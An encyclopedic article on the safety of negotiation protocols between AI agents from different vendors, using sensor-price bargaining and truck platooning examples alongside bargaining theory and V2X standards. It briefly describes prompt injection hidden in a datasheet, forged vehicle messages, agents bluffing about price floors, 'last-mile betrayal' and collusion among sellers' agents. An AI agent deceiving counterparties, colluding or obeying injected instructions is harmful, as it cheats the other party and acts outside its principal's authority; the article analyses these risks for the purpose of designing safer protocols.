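# Safety of Negotiation Protocols Between AI Agents From Different Vendors

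## What agents from different companies must agree on, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and can act without approval for each step. Two agents that serve different people often need to agree on something, such as a price, a delivery date or a place in a line of traffic. A negotiation protocol is the set of rules they use to reach that agreement. It specifies which messages each agent may send and in what order, what the messages mean, and when they become binding. Computer scientists have written such protocols since about 1980, and for a long time one team usually wrote all the agents that used them. Safety is harder to ensure when different companies build the agents, because neither company can check or repair the other's software.

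In commerce, AI agents still negotiate mostly with people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that agents from the firm Pactum already bargain with Walmart's suppliers at scale, but the suppliers' side is still human. Freight companies such as DHL use agents that haggle over rates by phone and email, also mostly with people. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a post from the research group of the software company Salesforce, points to personal assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which may soon deal with a car dealer's sales agent. Truck makers faced a narrow form of the problem of getting different companies' systems to work together years earlier, when they tried mixed-brand platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely and coordinate speed and braking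 by radio.

### Who stands behind an agent

Most agents now in the news consist of a large language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, other software carries it out, and then the model reads the result and plans again. The control software of a self-driving truck is also an agent, since it runs in a loop, though usually without a language model.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, the agent's actions ultimately count as the principal's. The vendor is the company that built the agent or the model it runs on. For example, a thermostat maker might rent a purchasing agent from a software firm, which runs it on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The thermostat maker is then the principal, and the software firm and the model developer are both vendors. The counterparty agent is the agent on the other side of the negotiation,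 which the thermostat maker's side cannot inspect or control.

Agents that represent different principals may still run on models from the same vendor. Reid and colleagues expect many counterparties to use the same few commercial models, and neither side would know this unless a contract required disclosure. Two agents with opposed goals may therefore have the same blind spots.

### Sensors and trucks

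Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are bargaining over 500 sensors. The buyer would pay up to $40 apiece, and the seller would accept as little as $31. These limits are called reservation prices, and each agent knows only its own. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the agents share an interest in reaching one, but they have opposing interests in the price. The price determines how they split the total gain of $4,500, which is $9 on each of 500 sensors. At $35.50, each side gains $2,250. At $38, the buyer gains $1,000 and the seller gains $3,500.

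When one truck follows another of a different make on a motorway, their agents must agree on the gap between the trucks. Engineers usually state this as a time gap, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by speed. At 80 km/h a truck covers about 22 metres a second, so a half-second gap is 11 metres. Closer following saves fuel, and the agents have little reason to compete over the gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) observes that when two autonomous vehicles share a road, the harm from a collision far exceeds anything either could gain by competing.

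The agents can still agree on a gap that is too short. Suppose the leading truck can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the follower at 5. From 80 km/h, the leader stops in 41 metres and the follower in 49, which uses up just over 8 metres of the 11-metre gap. A tenth of a second of delay uses up just over 2 more, and the trucks stop with well under a metre between them. The leader has no way to check the follower's braking figure. If the follower's brakes manage only 4.5 because its load is heavier than its agent reported, it needs 55 metres to stop and hits the truck in front.

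### What the company boundary changes

A company that owns both agents can read both logs, give both the same instructions and switch both off. When the agents belong to different companies, each company controls only its own agent and sees only its own logs, so it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened after an accident or a disputed order. The agents also have different objectives, and one that serves its principal perfectly may do so at the other principal's expense.

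Mistakes also become harder to undo. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises some days into the talks that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start. It closes above the new limit. Inside one company somebody would cancel the order, but here a seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. ($20,000 is also what 500 sensors cost at the buyer's ceiling. The same slip would put every price the two agents could possibly agree on beyond the buyer's authority.)

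How much this matters depends on what the two sides share. Agents that meet in a marketplace have common terms and perhaps someone to complain to. Agents that meet on the open internet may share nothing, and in that setting Reid and colleagues advise treating any counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

### The layers of a protocol

The term "protocol" covers several jobs, which different groups have developed to very different degrees. Moving messages between companies is the easy one. The layers above it handle identity, message format, meaning and commitment.

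Identity covers both who sent a message and whether that agent may make commitments for its company. An agent can prove that it belongs to the thermostat maker and still have no authority to spend $18,000.

The format sets the fields of a message and the order of messages. An offer might carry an item number, a quantity, a unit price and an expiry date, and an acceptance may only follow an offer. FIPA ACL, an earlier agent language, already had fields for sender, receiver and content, and distinguished a request from a proposal. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes it as the first organised effort at a common standard.

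Two well-built agents can interpret the same message differently without noticing. Suppose the leading truck sends "gap: 15". If its maker counts in tenths of a second, that is 33 metres at 80 km/h. If the follower's maker counts in metres, the follower closes to less than half that distance. Both agents accept the message as valid. For the sensors, "delivery by 1 March" may mean the day the goods leave the seller's warehouse or the day they reach the buyer's. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, examined 18 agent protocols and found that most had good support for transport and message structure but little for asking what the other side meant or confirming that both read a request the same way. Developers make up for this with prompts and custom code. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the same problem in FIPA ACL, whose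 messages could name the vocabulary they used but which had no procedure for reconciling two vocabularies. A published dictionary of units and trade terms would completely solve the truck problem. It would help less with agents that bargain in free-form English, because nobody can list the ambiguities in advance.

A commitment is a message or act that binds a party. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) defines it as an obligation that a debtor owes to a creditor. If the seller's agent offers 500 sensors at $35.50 each until Friday, the seller owes delivery if the buyer accepts in time. Acceptance makes that obligation unconditional, and the buyer then owes $17,750. Anyone who can read the messages can work out who owes what, so commitments are a better foundation than beliefs or intentions, which an outsider would have to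 look inside the agent to verify. However, *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) finds that current approaches specify meaning only informally.

*WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents, illustrates what a sound purchase commitment requires. Each side must keep its budget and reservation price private. The purchase order, the seller's acceptance and the finance department's approval must all carry the same transaction number, item, quantity, unit price and approval number. This prevents an agent from using an approval for 500 sensors at $35 to buy them at $39.

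One cross-company purchasing system shows that standards for negotiation are less mature than those for identity, payment and transport. According to MACH Alliance's *When your agent negotiates against someone else's*, the system's builders had published standards available for identity and payment. For transport, they used version 1.0 of A2A, an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors find one another and exchange tasks. For negotiation itself (offers, counter-offers and walking away), they found version 0.2.0 of a draft that warns against production use. They tested their work against a saved example and did not claim that it would work with anyone else's system.

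These agreements do not cover conduct. A seller's agent can prove its identity, fill in every field correctly, use each word in its agreed sense, and still claim that it cannot go below $37 when its floor is $31. Many human traders would call that ordinary bluffing. Salesforce, which sells business agents and so has an interest in the answer, distinguishes rules from standards. Software can follow a rule such as "Do not disclose customer data", but applying a standard, such as when hard bargaining becomes manipulation, requires judgement that no message format can replace.

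### What counts as safe

For the trucks, safety means above all that nobody crashes, including the driver of a car that cuts in between them. For the sensors, it means avoiding deals that the principal did not authorise, that ruin the principal, or that one side won by deception. Third parties matter here too, because two sellers' agents may cooperate in ways that harm their customers.

A deal can be safe even if it is a poor bargain for one side. If the buyer's agent settles at $39, the seller gets $4,000 of the gain and the buyer gets $500, but the buyer is still better off than with no deal and can fault only its own agent. A firm whose agent settles this way on every order might reasonably want a stricter definition of safety.

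The two cases differ most when talks break down. Until either side commits, the buyer's agent can walk away and lose only its share of the gain. A truck 11 metres behind another can't safely disengage at once. It needs a fallback, the behaviour an agent adopts when it can no longer rely on its counterparty's messages. For instance, it could slow down until the gap is wide enough for its own radar and brakes, but it would remain at risk of a collision for the seconds this takes.

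### Honest failure, attack and cheating

The remedy for a failure depends heavily on whether anyone did wrong. In an honest failure, nobody cheats but the outcome is still bad. In an attack, one side subverts the other's software. In a third kind of failure, one or both sides cheat within the rules, sending valid messages and using software that works as designed.

Honest failure is the easiest of these to underrate. Suppose the seller's agent can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer and believes the buyer's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from $31 to $51. A price *p* then succeeds with probability (51 − *p*)/20 and earns *p* − 31, so the expected profit per sensor is (*p* − 31)(51 − *p*)/20. This peaks at $5.00 when the price is $41, compared with $4.95 at $40. The agent asks for $41, the buyer's agent declines, and $4,500 of gain is lost although neither agent lied or malfunctioned.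 Counter-offers would rescue many such deals, but not all. Hammond and colleagues cite a 1983 result by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when buyer and seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Because the obstacle is incentives, more capable agents will not necessarily remove it.

Extra information does not always help. Venkit and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. When they told the sellers' agents what the buyer cared about most, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22% and the sellers did worse. Informed agents could identify the other side's priorities more than 70% of the time. The sellers then conceded the buyer's preferred models and colours and moved the final price by less than $1,000.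 This looks more like poor bargaining than a problem for bargaining theory, since the sellers' agents were told the buyer's priorities, not the most the buyer would pay, and made little use of what they knew.

Agents can fail without deceiving each other if they follow conflicting conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which vehicles pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Although each agent did what it had learned, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old and the experimenters chose rules that conflict, so this rate does not estimate how often real vehicles would fail. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science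 and Resources that introduces the study by Reid and colleagues, makes the general point that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system.

If a truck broadcasts the wrong speed because its sensor has failed, that is also an honest failure. "Misbehaviour" covers any departure from the protocol or from honest conduct, whether through fault, attack or design, so it does not always mean that someone is to blame.

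Attacks on language-model agents often use prompt injection, which is text in a message or document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A seller could hide an instruction in a datasheet for the buyer's agent to accept $60. The equivalent attack on a truck might be a forged radio message that the vehicle ahead is speeding up, and outsiders can try either kind of attack.

An agent can cheat within the rules, without breaking into another system. The false floor of $37 is one example, and a truck maker that knowingly overstates how well its brakes work would be another. Reid and colleagues also describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. An agent may do these things without being told to, because it can arrive at a deceptive strategy on its own while working towards the goal its principal gave it. With language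 models, the distinction between cheating and an attack is less clear, since both arrive as text. A person would read "Our policy requires you to confirm today" as a pressure tactic, but a badly built agent may obey it.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures differently, by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, like the drivers and the ambulance. Conflict is any outcome between agents with different goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. This includes both honest failures, like the sensor deal that failed at $41, and cheating, like a lie that ruins a deal. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as sellers' agents keeping prices up together. It counts as cheating by both sides, though agents may start colluding without being told to. Attacks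 have no separate category. Hammond and colleagues treat security as one of seven risk factors, along with private information and the difficulty of making believable promises, that can cause failures largely regardless of what the agents want.

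## The first negotiation protocols and their limits, 1980 to 2005

The first well-known negotiation protocol for computers largely avoided conflicts of interest because all the machines using it were working on the same problem. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) modelled negotiation on firms bidding for contracts, so that a network of computers could divide up work without a central controller. Later researchers gave each agent its own interests and found that agents could then gain by lying, that no protocol could guarantee every worthwhile deal, and that an outsider often could not tell whether an agent was using its messages properly.

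### Contract Net

Smith's main example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some of its computers, or nodes, have sensors but little processing power. Others can process signals but have no sensors, so they need to recruit nodes that have them. The node that hands out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Any node can play either role, and a contractor can split its task into subtasks and become their manager.

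Node 25 starts the exchange by broadcasting an announcement that requests signal data and gives the node's position, the conditions a bidder must meet (a sensor, and a location in area A), the details a bid should contain, and a deadline. Nodes that meet the conditions compare this announcement with others they have heard. A sensor node selects the nearest manager, because distance can make communication harder, and sends its bid just before that manager's deadline. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors. Node 25 ranks the bids, chooses a group of nodes that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends each of them an award. Node 42's award names the two sensors it must use. The contractor can send interim reports with partial results, and it sends a final report when it finishes.

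Bids are binding, so a node that wins two awards has to do both jobs, one after the other. Letting nodes refuse awards would have required extra messages. The manager, however, can end a contract with a termination message, and the protocol provides no compensation for the contractor. Between companies, this could hurt a contractor that had already ordered parts or turned away other customers.

Smith planned for nodes that break down. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this, announce the task again and award it to another node. But nothing in the exchange guards against a false bid. The manager accepts node 42's description of its own sensors, which was reasonable when no node had anything to gain by lying. If the buyer in the sensor example used Contract Net to find a supplier, a seller's agent could win the award by claiming stock that it did not have, and the buyer would find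 out only on the delivery date.

In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) pointed out that Contract Net's agents bid for work without any stated reason to want it. In their own model, two agents deliver letters around a town, each trying only to shorten its own walk, and they can swap letters before they set out.

### The monotonic concession protocol

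In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Zlotkin set out a solution in which the two agents start far apart and move towards each other. They called it the monotonic concession protocol, although Endriss notes in *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006) that the basic ideas are decades older.

In each round of the monotonic concession protocol, two agents propose deals at the same time. After the first round, each must either repeat its last proposal or make one that the other agent likes better. They reach agreement when either agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end without a deal. Endriss (2006) explains in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* that the talks must end eventually because the number of possible deals is finite and every concession rules some out.

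These rules leave open who should give way. Rosenschein and Zlotkin took their answer from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who proposed that the agent less willing to risk a breakdown should concede. An agent's willingness to risk conflict is

*Z* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

where *a* is what the agent would gain from its own proposal and *b* is what it would gain from the other side's. The agent with the lower *Z* concedes, and if the two are equal, both do.

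Suppose the buyer offers $32 per sensor and the seller asks $38. With its ceiling of $40, the buyer would gain $8 at its own price and $2 at the seller's, so its *Z* is 6/8, or 0.75. This is the highest risk of breakdown it should accept. If the seller will refuse to move with probability *p*, holding firm is worth 8(1 − *p*) to the buyer and accepting the seller's price is worth 2, so holding firm is better only while *p* is below 0.75. The seller, with its floor of $31, would gain $7 at its own price and $1 at the buyer's, so its *Z* is 6/7, or about 0.86. The buyer concedes because its *Z* is lower.

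The buyer should concede just enough that the seller has to move next. If the agents bargain in whole dollars, an offer of $33 is enough, because it gives both sides the same *Z*. The rest of the talks would run like this:

| Round | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Buyer's *Z* | Seller's *Z* | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32 | $38 | 6/8 | 6/7 | Buyer |
| 2 | $33 | $38 | 5/7 | 5/7 | Both |
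| 3 | $34 | $37 | 3/6 | 3/6 | Both |
| 4 | $35 | $36 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Both |
| 5 | $36 | $35 | – | – | Agreement |

In round 5 the proposals cross, so each side prefers the other's proposal to its own, and a coin toss settles the price at $35 or $36. Zeuthen's rule leads to the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which in a simple price negotiation means splitting the difference.

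A designer can exploit the last round. If the buyer's designer knows that the seller's agent follows the rule, the designer can program the buyer's agent to stay at $35. The seller then comes down to $35, and the buyer pays that for certain instead of $35.50 on average, which saves it $250 on the order. If the seller's designer does the same, neither agent concedes and the companies lose the entire $4,500 gain. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted a strategy that a company could announce publicly without letting other designers exploit it, so they had the agents choose at random whether to concede in the last round. With these numbers, each agent would concede with probability 8/9, and neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. The talks would collapse one time in 81. Endriss describes a simpler alternative without this risk, in which each agent makes a single proposal and the proposal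 with the higher product of gains wins.

Both versions require each agent to know the other's gains. The buyer can't calculate the seller's 6/7 without knowing its $31 floor, which the seller wants to hide.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered having the agents declare their private information before negotiating, and found that an agent could benefit from lying. In one example, agent A has two letters to deliver and agent B has one, and either agent alone would have to walk 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, which saves each of them 4 units on average. But A can hide the letter addressed close to the post office. The only sensible deal is then for B to deliver the other two, since B would pass the address of A's declared letter anyway. A walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6. Even an infinite fine for lying would not deter A,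 because nobody would find out. However, the lie no longer benefits A if the agents may also agree to toss a weighted coin. A then has a 3/8 chance of having to deliver everything, and saves only 3.75 units on average.

In that example, a change to the rules removed the incentive to lie, but this is harder to do with prices. Suppose the buyer and seller of the sensors both declare their limits and the protocol sets the price halfway between them. A seller that falsely declares a floor of $37 gets $38.50 instead of $35.50, or $1,500 more on the order, and the buyer can't learn the true floor from the delivered sensors. If the buyer also declares a ceiling of $36, no price seems to suit both sides and the deal fails.

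### The deals that no protocol can guarantee

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, better rules cannot fully solve this problem. Their model has one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, which could be a lot of 500 sensors sold together. Each side knows its own valuation and treats the other's as random. The two valuations are independent, each can fall anywhere within a certain range, and the ranges overlap. Both sides are risk-neutral and value money the same whether or not they have the object. Under these conditions, no procedure can complete every trade in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless it receives an outside subsidy or leaves someone expecting to do worse than if they had not taken part.

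The theorem covers procedures that nobody has invented yet, because any bargaining game has an equivalent version with a broker. Each side tells the broker its valuation in confidence, and the broker plays the game as that side would have played it. If lying to the broker were profitable, playing the original game differently would have been profitable too. It is therefore enough to study games in which both sides tell a broker the truth, however many rounds and counter-offers the original game had.

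The obstacle is easiest to see when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the average gain is 1/6, counting the cases with no worthwhile trade as zero. The procedure has to leave the seller an average gain of 1/6 to keep it from overstating its cost, and the buyer the same amount to keep it from understating its value. Together they need 1/3, but the trades produce only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6.

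Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time and trade at the average of the two only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. When the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are both uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. Most sellers therefore ask for more than their cost, and most buyers offer less than their value, so they trade only if *v* is at least *c* + 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game achieves a higher average gain in this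 case.

For the sensors, suppose both limits could lie anywhere between $26 and $46. The agents then trade only if the buyer's ceiling is at least $5 above the seller's floor. A buyer with a $40 ceiling offers $37 and a seller with a $31 floor asks for $34.33, so they trade at about $35.67. If the seller's floor were $36, the seller would ask for $37.67, which is more than the buyer's offer, and the two would miss out on a gain of $2,000.

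A much cruder protocol does nearly as well in the uniform case. The marketplace fixes the price at 1/2 in advance and each side can only accept or refuse, so neither can gain by lying. The average gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. When the other side's agent may be built to deceive, removing the benefit of lying seems worth giving up about nine percentage points of the maximum gain.

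The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that full efficiency can also be possible when the traders' wealth affects how much they value the object, though this probably matters little to a firm placing an $18,000 order. Competition is likely to help more. The paper also cites a series of results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a buyer's agent that can approach many suppliers is less limited by the theorem than one that depends on a single supplier. Inspecting the agents would not solve the problem, because a buyer whose agent had to reveal its maximum price could give the agent a lower one.

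A two-party protocol therefore can't guarantee that agents will always find a deal when one exists, but the theorem does not prevent it from blocking unauthorised purchases or holding agents to their agreements.

### Messages defined by beliefs

The two main attempts to standardise the meaning of agents' messages in the 1990s were KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, and FIPA ACL, the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both drew on speech-act theory, which treats utterances as actions, and both defined messages largely by the sender's state of mind. A KQML agent that tells another agent a fact is reporting what is in its own knowledge base. A FIPA agent may inform another that sensors are in stock only if it believes this, does not think the other already knows, and intends the other to believe it.

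These definitions suit cooperative agents but fit negotiation badly. Read strictly, FIPA's rule does not allow an agent to close the talks with "so the price is $35.50", because both sides already know this. Wooldridge (1999) noted in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that neither FIPA ACL nor the original KQML had messages that commit the sender to a course of action. FIPA did have a message for making proposals, but defined it in terms of intentions too.

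The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh also both raised a more basic objection in 1998. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine if an agent was respecting a language's definitions. Anyone can check whether a message has the right fields, but to check FIPA's "inform", the observer would have to show that the sender's program believes what it sends, and nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs to programs in general. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, adds that under the theories of the time, even someone who knew every detail of an agent's construction could not uniquely determine its beliefs. A buyer who suspected a seller's agent of violating the standard would therefore have had no way to prove it.

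Wooldridge's own solution, in the 1999 paper, was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that a tester can derive from a program. By this definition, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation in which the agent's internal state would be the same. The tester can then try to prove that the agent sends only what it knows. This requires the agent's program, which companies seldom show to their trading partners. (The designers of A2A assume that they won't.)

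### Public commitments

Singh's solution was to define messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. A person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they had in mind. Each commitment has a debtor who owes it, a creditor to whom it is owed, and a group within which it applies, such as a marketplace. A seller's agent that tells the buyer the sensors are in stock is committed to this being true, to believing it, and to having reason to know it. If it promises delivery, it is committed to delivering, to intending to do so, and to being able to. For requests, Singh assumes that the receiver has already agreed to accept them from the sender. Strangers usually have no such agreement, so a request between them binds no one until the receiver explicitly accepts it.

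This works well for promises about visible events. If the messages show that the seller promised 500 sensors by 1 March and the warehouse records show that none arrived, the buyer can prove a breach without knowing anything about the seller's software. The promise must include a deadline, because Singh's formal definition requires only that the promised event eventually happen. A seller that promised sensors without a deadline and hadn't delivered by April could still deliver in May, so no record, however long, would prove a breach. The "commit" message in Wooldridge's 1999 paper comes closer to what a buyer needs, because the sender promises to act before a stated condition becomes true.

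Statements about private facts are harder to police. A seller's agent that claims it can't go below $37 publicly commits itself to the truth of that claim, but the buyer still can't check it. Singh accepts that agents in open environments cannot safely determine whether others are sincere. The buyer might catch a lie by luck, for example if the seller offered another customer $34 the next day. The commitment would then give the buyer grounds for complaint, but it would not have helped uncover the lie.

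Someone also has to enforce the commitments. Singh accepts that an agent may break any of them, and relies on further commitments to specify what happens next, such as a refund for late delivery. But an agent can break those too, so somebody outside the exchange must be able to make it pay. A marketplace that holds deposits could do this for its members, but when two agents meet on the open internet, there may be no one with power over both. Even a court or marketplace would need a reliable record. If the buyer's log contains an acceptance that is missing from the seller's log, an outsider can't tell whether the message was lost or one side altered its log, unless the seller's agent signed a receipt.

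Penalties after the event are much less useful for trucks. If the following truck's brakes are weaker than promised, investigators may be able to prove the breach, but only after that truck has hit the one in front. The leading truck needs evidence about the follower's brakes before the gap closes, or a gap wide enough that a false braking figure does not cause a crash.

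## Vehicles that talk to each other: standards, certificates and the fight over the radio, 1999 to 2026

Connected vehicles already exchange radio messages many times a second, mostly to report where they are and how they are moving. The messages seldom include how hard a truck could brake. Reporting position and movement is the most common use of V2X, or vehicle-to-everything communication, which covers short radio messages between vehicles and between vehicles and the roadside. SAE International, an engineering society based in the United States, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, write most of the Western standards for V2X. Vehicles on public roads already use their standards for reporting position and speed. The standards for asking another vehicle to do something are much newer, and ETSI's is still a draft.

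### What a vehicle broadcasts

The American format is the basic safety message, which SAE defines in standard J2735. The core of each message contains a temporary identifier, the time, and the vehicle's position (with an estimate of its accuracy), speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle, brake status, length and width. A vehicle normally sends ten messages a second, and fewer when the channel is crowded. It can also attach optional data, such as its recent path or a flag for hard braking.

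European vehicles send a cooperative awareness message (CAM) with similar contents, at a rate that varies with the vehicle's motion. A vehicle sends a new CAM when it has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than half a metre per second or turned more than 4 degrees since the last one. It sends at least one message a second and at most ten. A truck at a steady 80 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.18 seconds, so it sends about five a second.

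These messages are not negotiation, because they have no particular addressee, call for no reply and do not commit the sender to any future action. A leading truck that has just reported 80 km/h with its brakes off can brake hard a tenth of a second later without breaking any commitment. The brake field also shows only whether the brakes are on, so the follower with the heavy load and weak brakes would look normal.

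### Four classes of cooperation

The SAE standard J3216 classifies cooperative driving by how much a message requires of its receiver. SAE revised it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025).

Basic safety messages and CAMs belong to the lowest class, status-sharing. *Status-sharing cooperation*, an entry in Connected Automated Driving's online glossary, gives another example, in which equipment at a crosswalk sends a radio warning that a pedestrian is approaching. In intent-sharing, the sender also shares what it plans to do. For example, a traffic signal can broadcast when it will change, so that an approaching automated vehicle can adjust its speed and avoid an emergency stop.

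Agreement-seeking goes further, because the sender proposes a plan for somebody else. Connected Automated Driving's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* describes the difference as one between "What I plan to do" and "What I want you to do". This is the only one of the four classes built around negotiation. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) describes forms ranging from a simple yes or no, through counter-proposals between two vehicles, to several rounds among a group. ETSI thinks group bargaining could find the best paths for everyone but would add complexity.

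In the prescriptive class, the sender gives directions. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes roadside equipment directing a merge, and ETSI's examples include police stopping a dangerous vehicle and an ambulance clearing a corridor. ETSI still wants the receiving vehicle to check the message and be able to refuse it. It compares a prescriptive message to a red light, which the car has to act on for itself.

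### One lane merge

If an accident closes the right-hand lane of a motorway, a truck in that lane has to move left, and a truck of another make may be in the way. ETSI's study covers this case as manoeuvre coordination, and SAE's standard for it is J3186. The details below come from *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) and later work by the same group, at a Spanish university and Toyota. The group built a working version modelled on J3186 and tested it in simulation.

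1. Both trucks broadcast the path they intend to follow over the next few seconds, at least once a second. From these messages, the merging truck works out that the two paths conflict.
2. The merging truck sends a request every 100 milliseconds. The request identifies both trucks and the manoeuvre, and gives the time it started and the time it should finish. If no acceptance arrives within a second, the merging truck gives up.
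3. To accept, the other truck sends a response every 100 milliseconds. To refuse, it just goes on broadcasting its own intended path, and does so promptly so that the merging truck isn't left waiting.
4. The merging truck confirms. The other truck then slows at 2 metres per second squared for one second, holds its new speed, and reports that it is carrying out the manoeuvre.
5. The merging truck moves over once the gap is wide enough, and its return to ordinary messages ends the agreement. If there is still no gap three seconds after the planned finish, both trucks drop the agreement. The whole exchange takes eight seconds at most.

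One second of this gentle braking slows the truck by about 7 km/h, which widens the gap in front by 1 metre in that second and by 2 metres in every second afterwards. After five seconds the gap has grown by 9 metres, so a 16-metre truck can fit only if there was already a fair amount of room.

The agreement alone doesn't make the lane change safe, because lost messages can leave only one truck acting on it. If all the confirmations get lost, the other truck abandons the agreement after a second, while the merging truck still relies on a gap. Another acknowledgement wouldn't solve this, since it could get lost too. ETSI therefore requires the merging vehicle to detect the gap with its own sensors before it moves. A lost message then delays the truck by a few seconds, when it could otherwise steer into an occupied lane.

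ETSI also has a rule for vehicles whose makers disagree about what is safe. In its example, a vehicle joining a motorway accepts being less than a second from a collision course with a vehicle already there, which requires more than a second. The joining vehicle therefore detects no conflict. If the conflict persists, every vehicle involved must use a fallback, typically slowing down, regardless of which has right of way. If no vehicle makes room for the truck in the closed lane, the truck must stop before the obstacle, as it would without a radio.

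### Who gives way, and how often it works

ETSI's study proposes that vehicles attach a "cooperation cost" to each path they exchange. The value is −1 for the best path a vehicle could take if all others made way, and +1 for the least convenient path it would accept to help another vehicle. A vehicle that receives a request for help plans a path that would satisfy the request, calculates that path's cooperation cost, and accepts if the value is low enough.

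There is no standard formula for the cost, and ETSI expects vehicles from different makers to give different costs for the same path. It treats the numbers as a rough guide. Like the sensor seller's declared floor price, the cost is open to exaggeration, because no other vehicle can check it. A maker whose cars overstated their costs would shorten their trips slightly. This may never matter much, since the stakes on any one merge are tiny, but it is an odd gap in a protocol meant for competing companies.

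In the 2024 simulations, the more immediate problem was that vehicles often didn't complete the manoeuvres they had agreed on. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated ordinary lane changes on a 5-kilometre motorway with three lanes each way. In light traffic, with 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane, 62% of attempts succeeded. At 25 vehicles per kilometre, 27% did. Lost messages caused fewer than one failure per thousand attempts. In the denser traffic, a quarter of attempts failed because the other vehicle was already busy with another vehicle's manoeuvre, and 43% failed because traffic changed after the vehicles had agreed and the lane change didn't happen in time.

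Even without an accident, a failed agreement means that a vehicle, and perhaps the traffic behind it, slowed down for nothing, so it helps to end hopeless agreements early. J3186 includes cancellation but leaves implementers to decide when and how to do it. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) specifies both. The merging vehicle cancels when it no longer has a reason to change lanes, and repeats the cancellation every 100 milliseconds. The other vehicle stops making room as soon as it receives a cancellation, and must send its next message within 100 milliseconds to show that it has done so.

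Cancellation halved the average time that vehicles spent on unsuccessful manoeuvres. In medium and heavy traffic, they used the time saved to start 20–30% more manoeuvres, but successful manoeuvres rose by only 5–7% because most of the extra attempts failed or were cancelled. These results assume unusually good predictions of how the surrounding traffic will move. Only the vehicle that asked for help can send an explicit cancellation message, but if the helper returns to ordinary messages, the requesting vehicle will treat the agreement as over.

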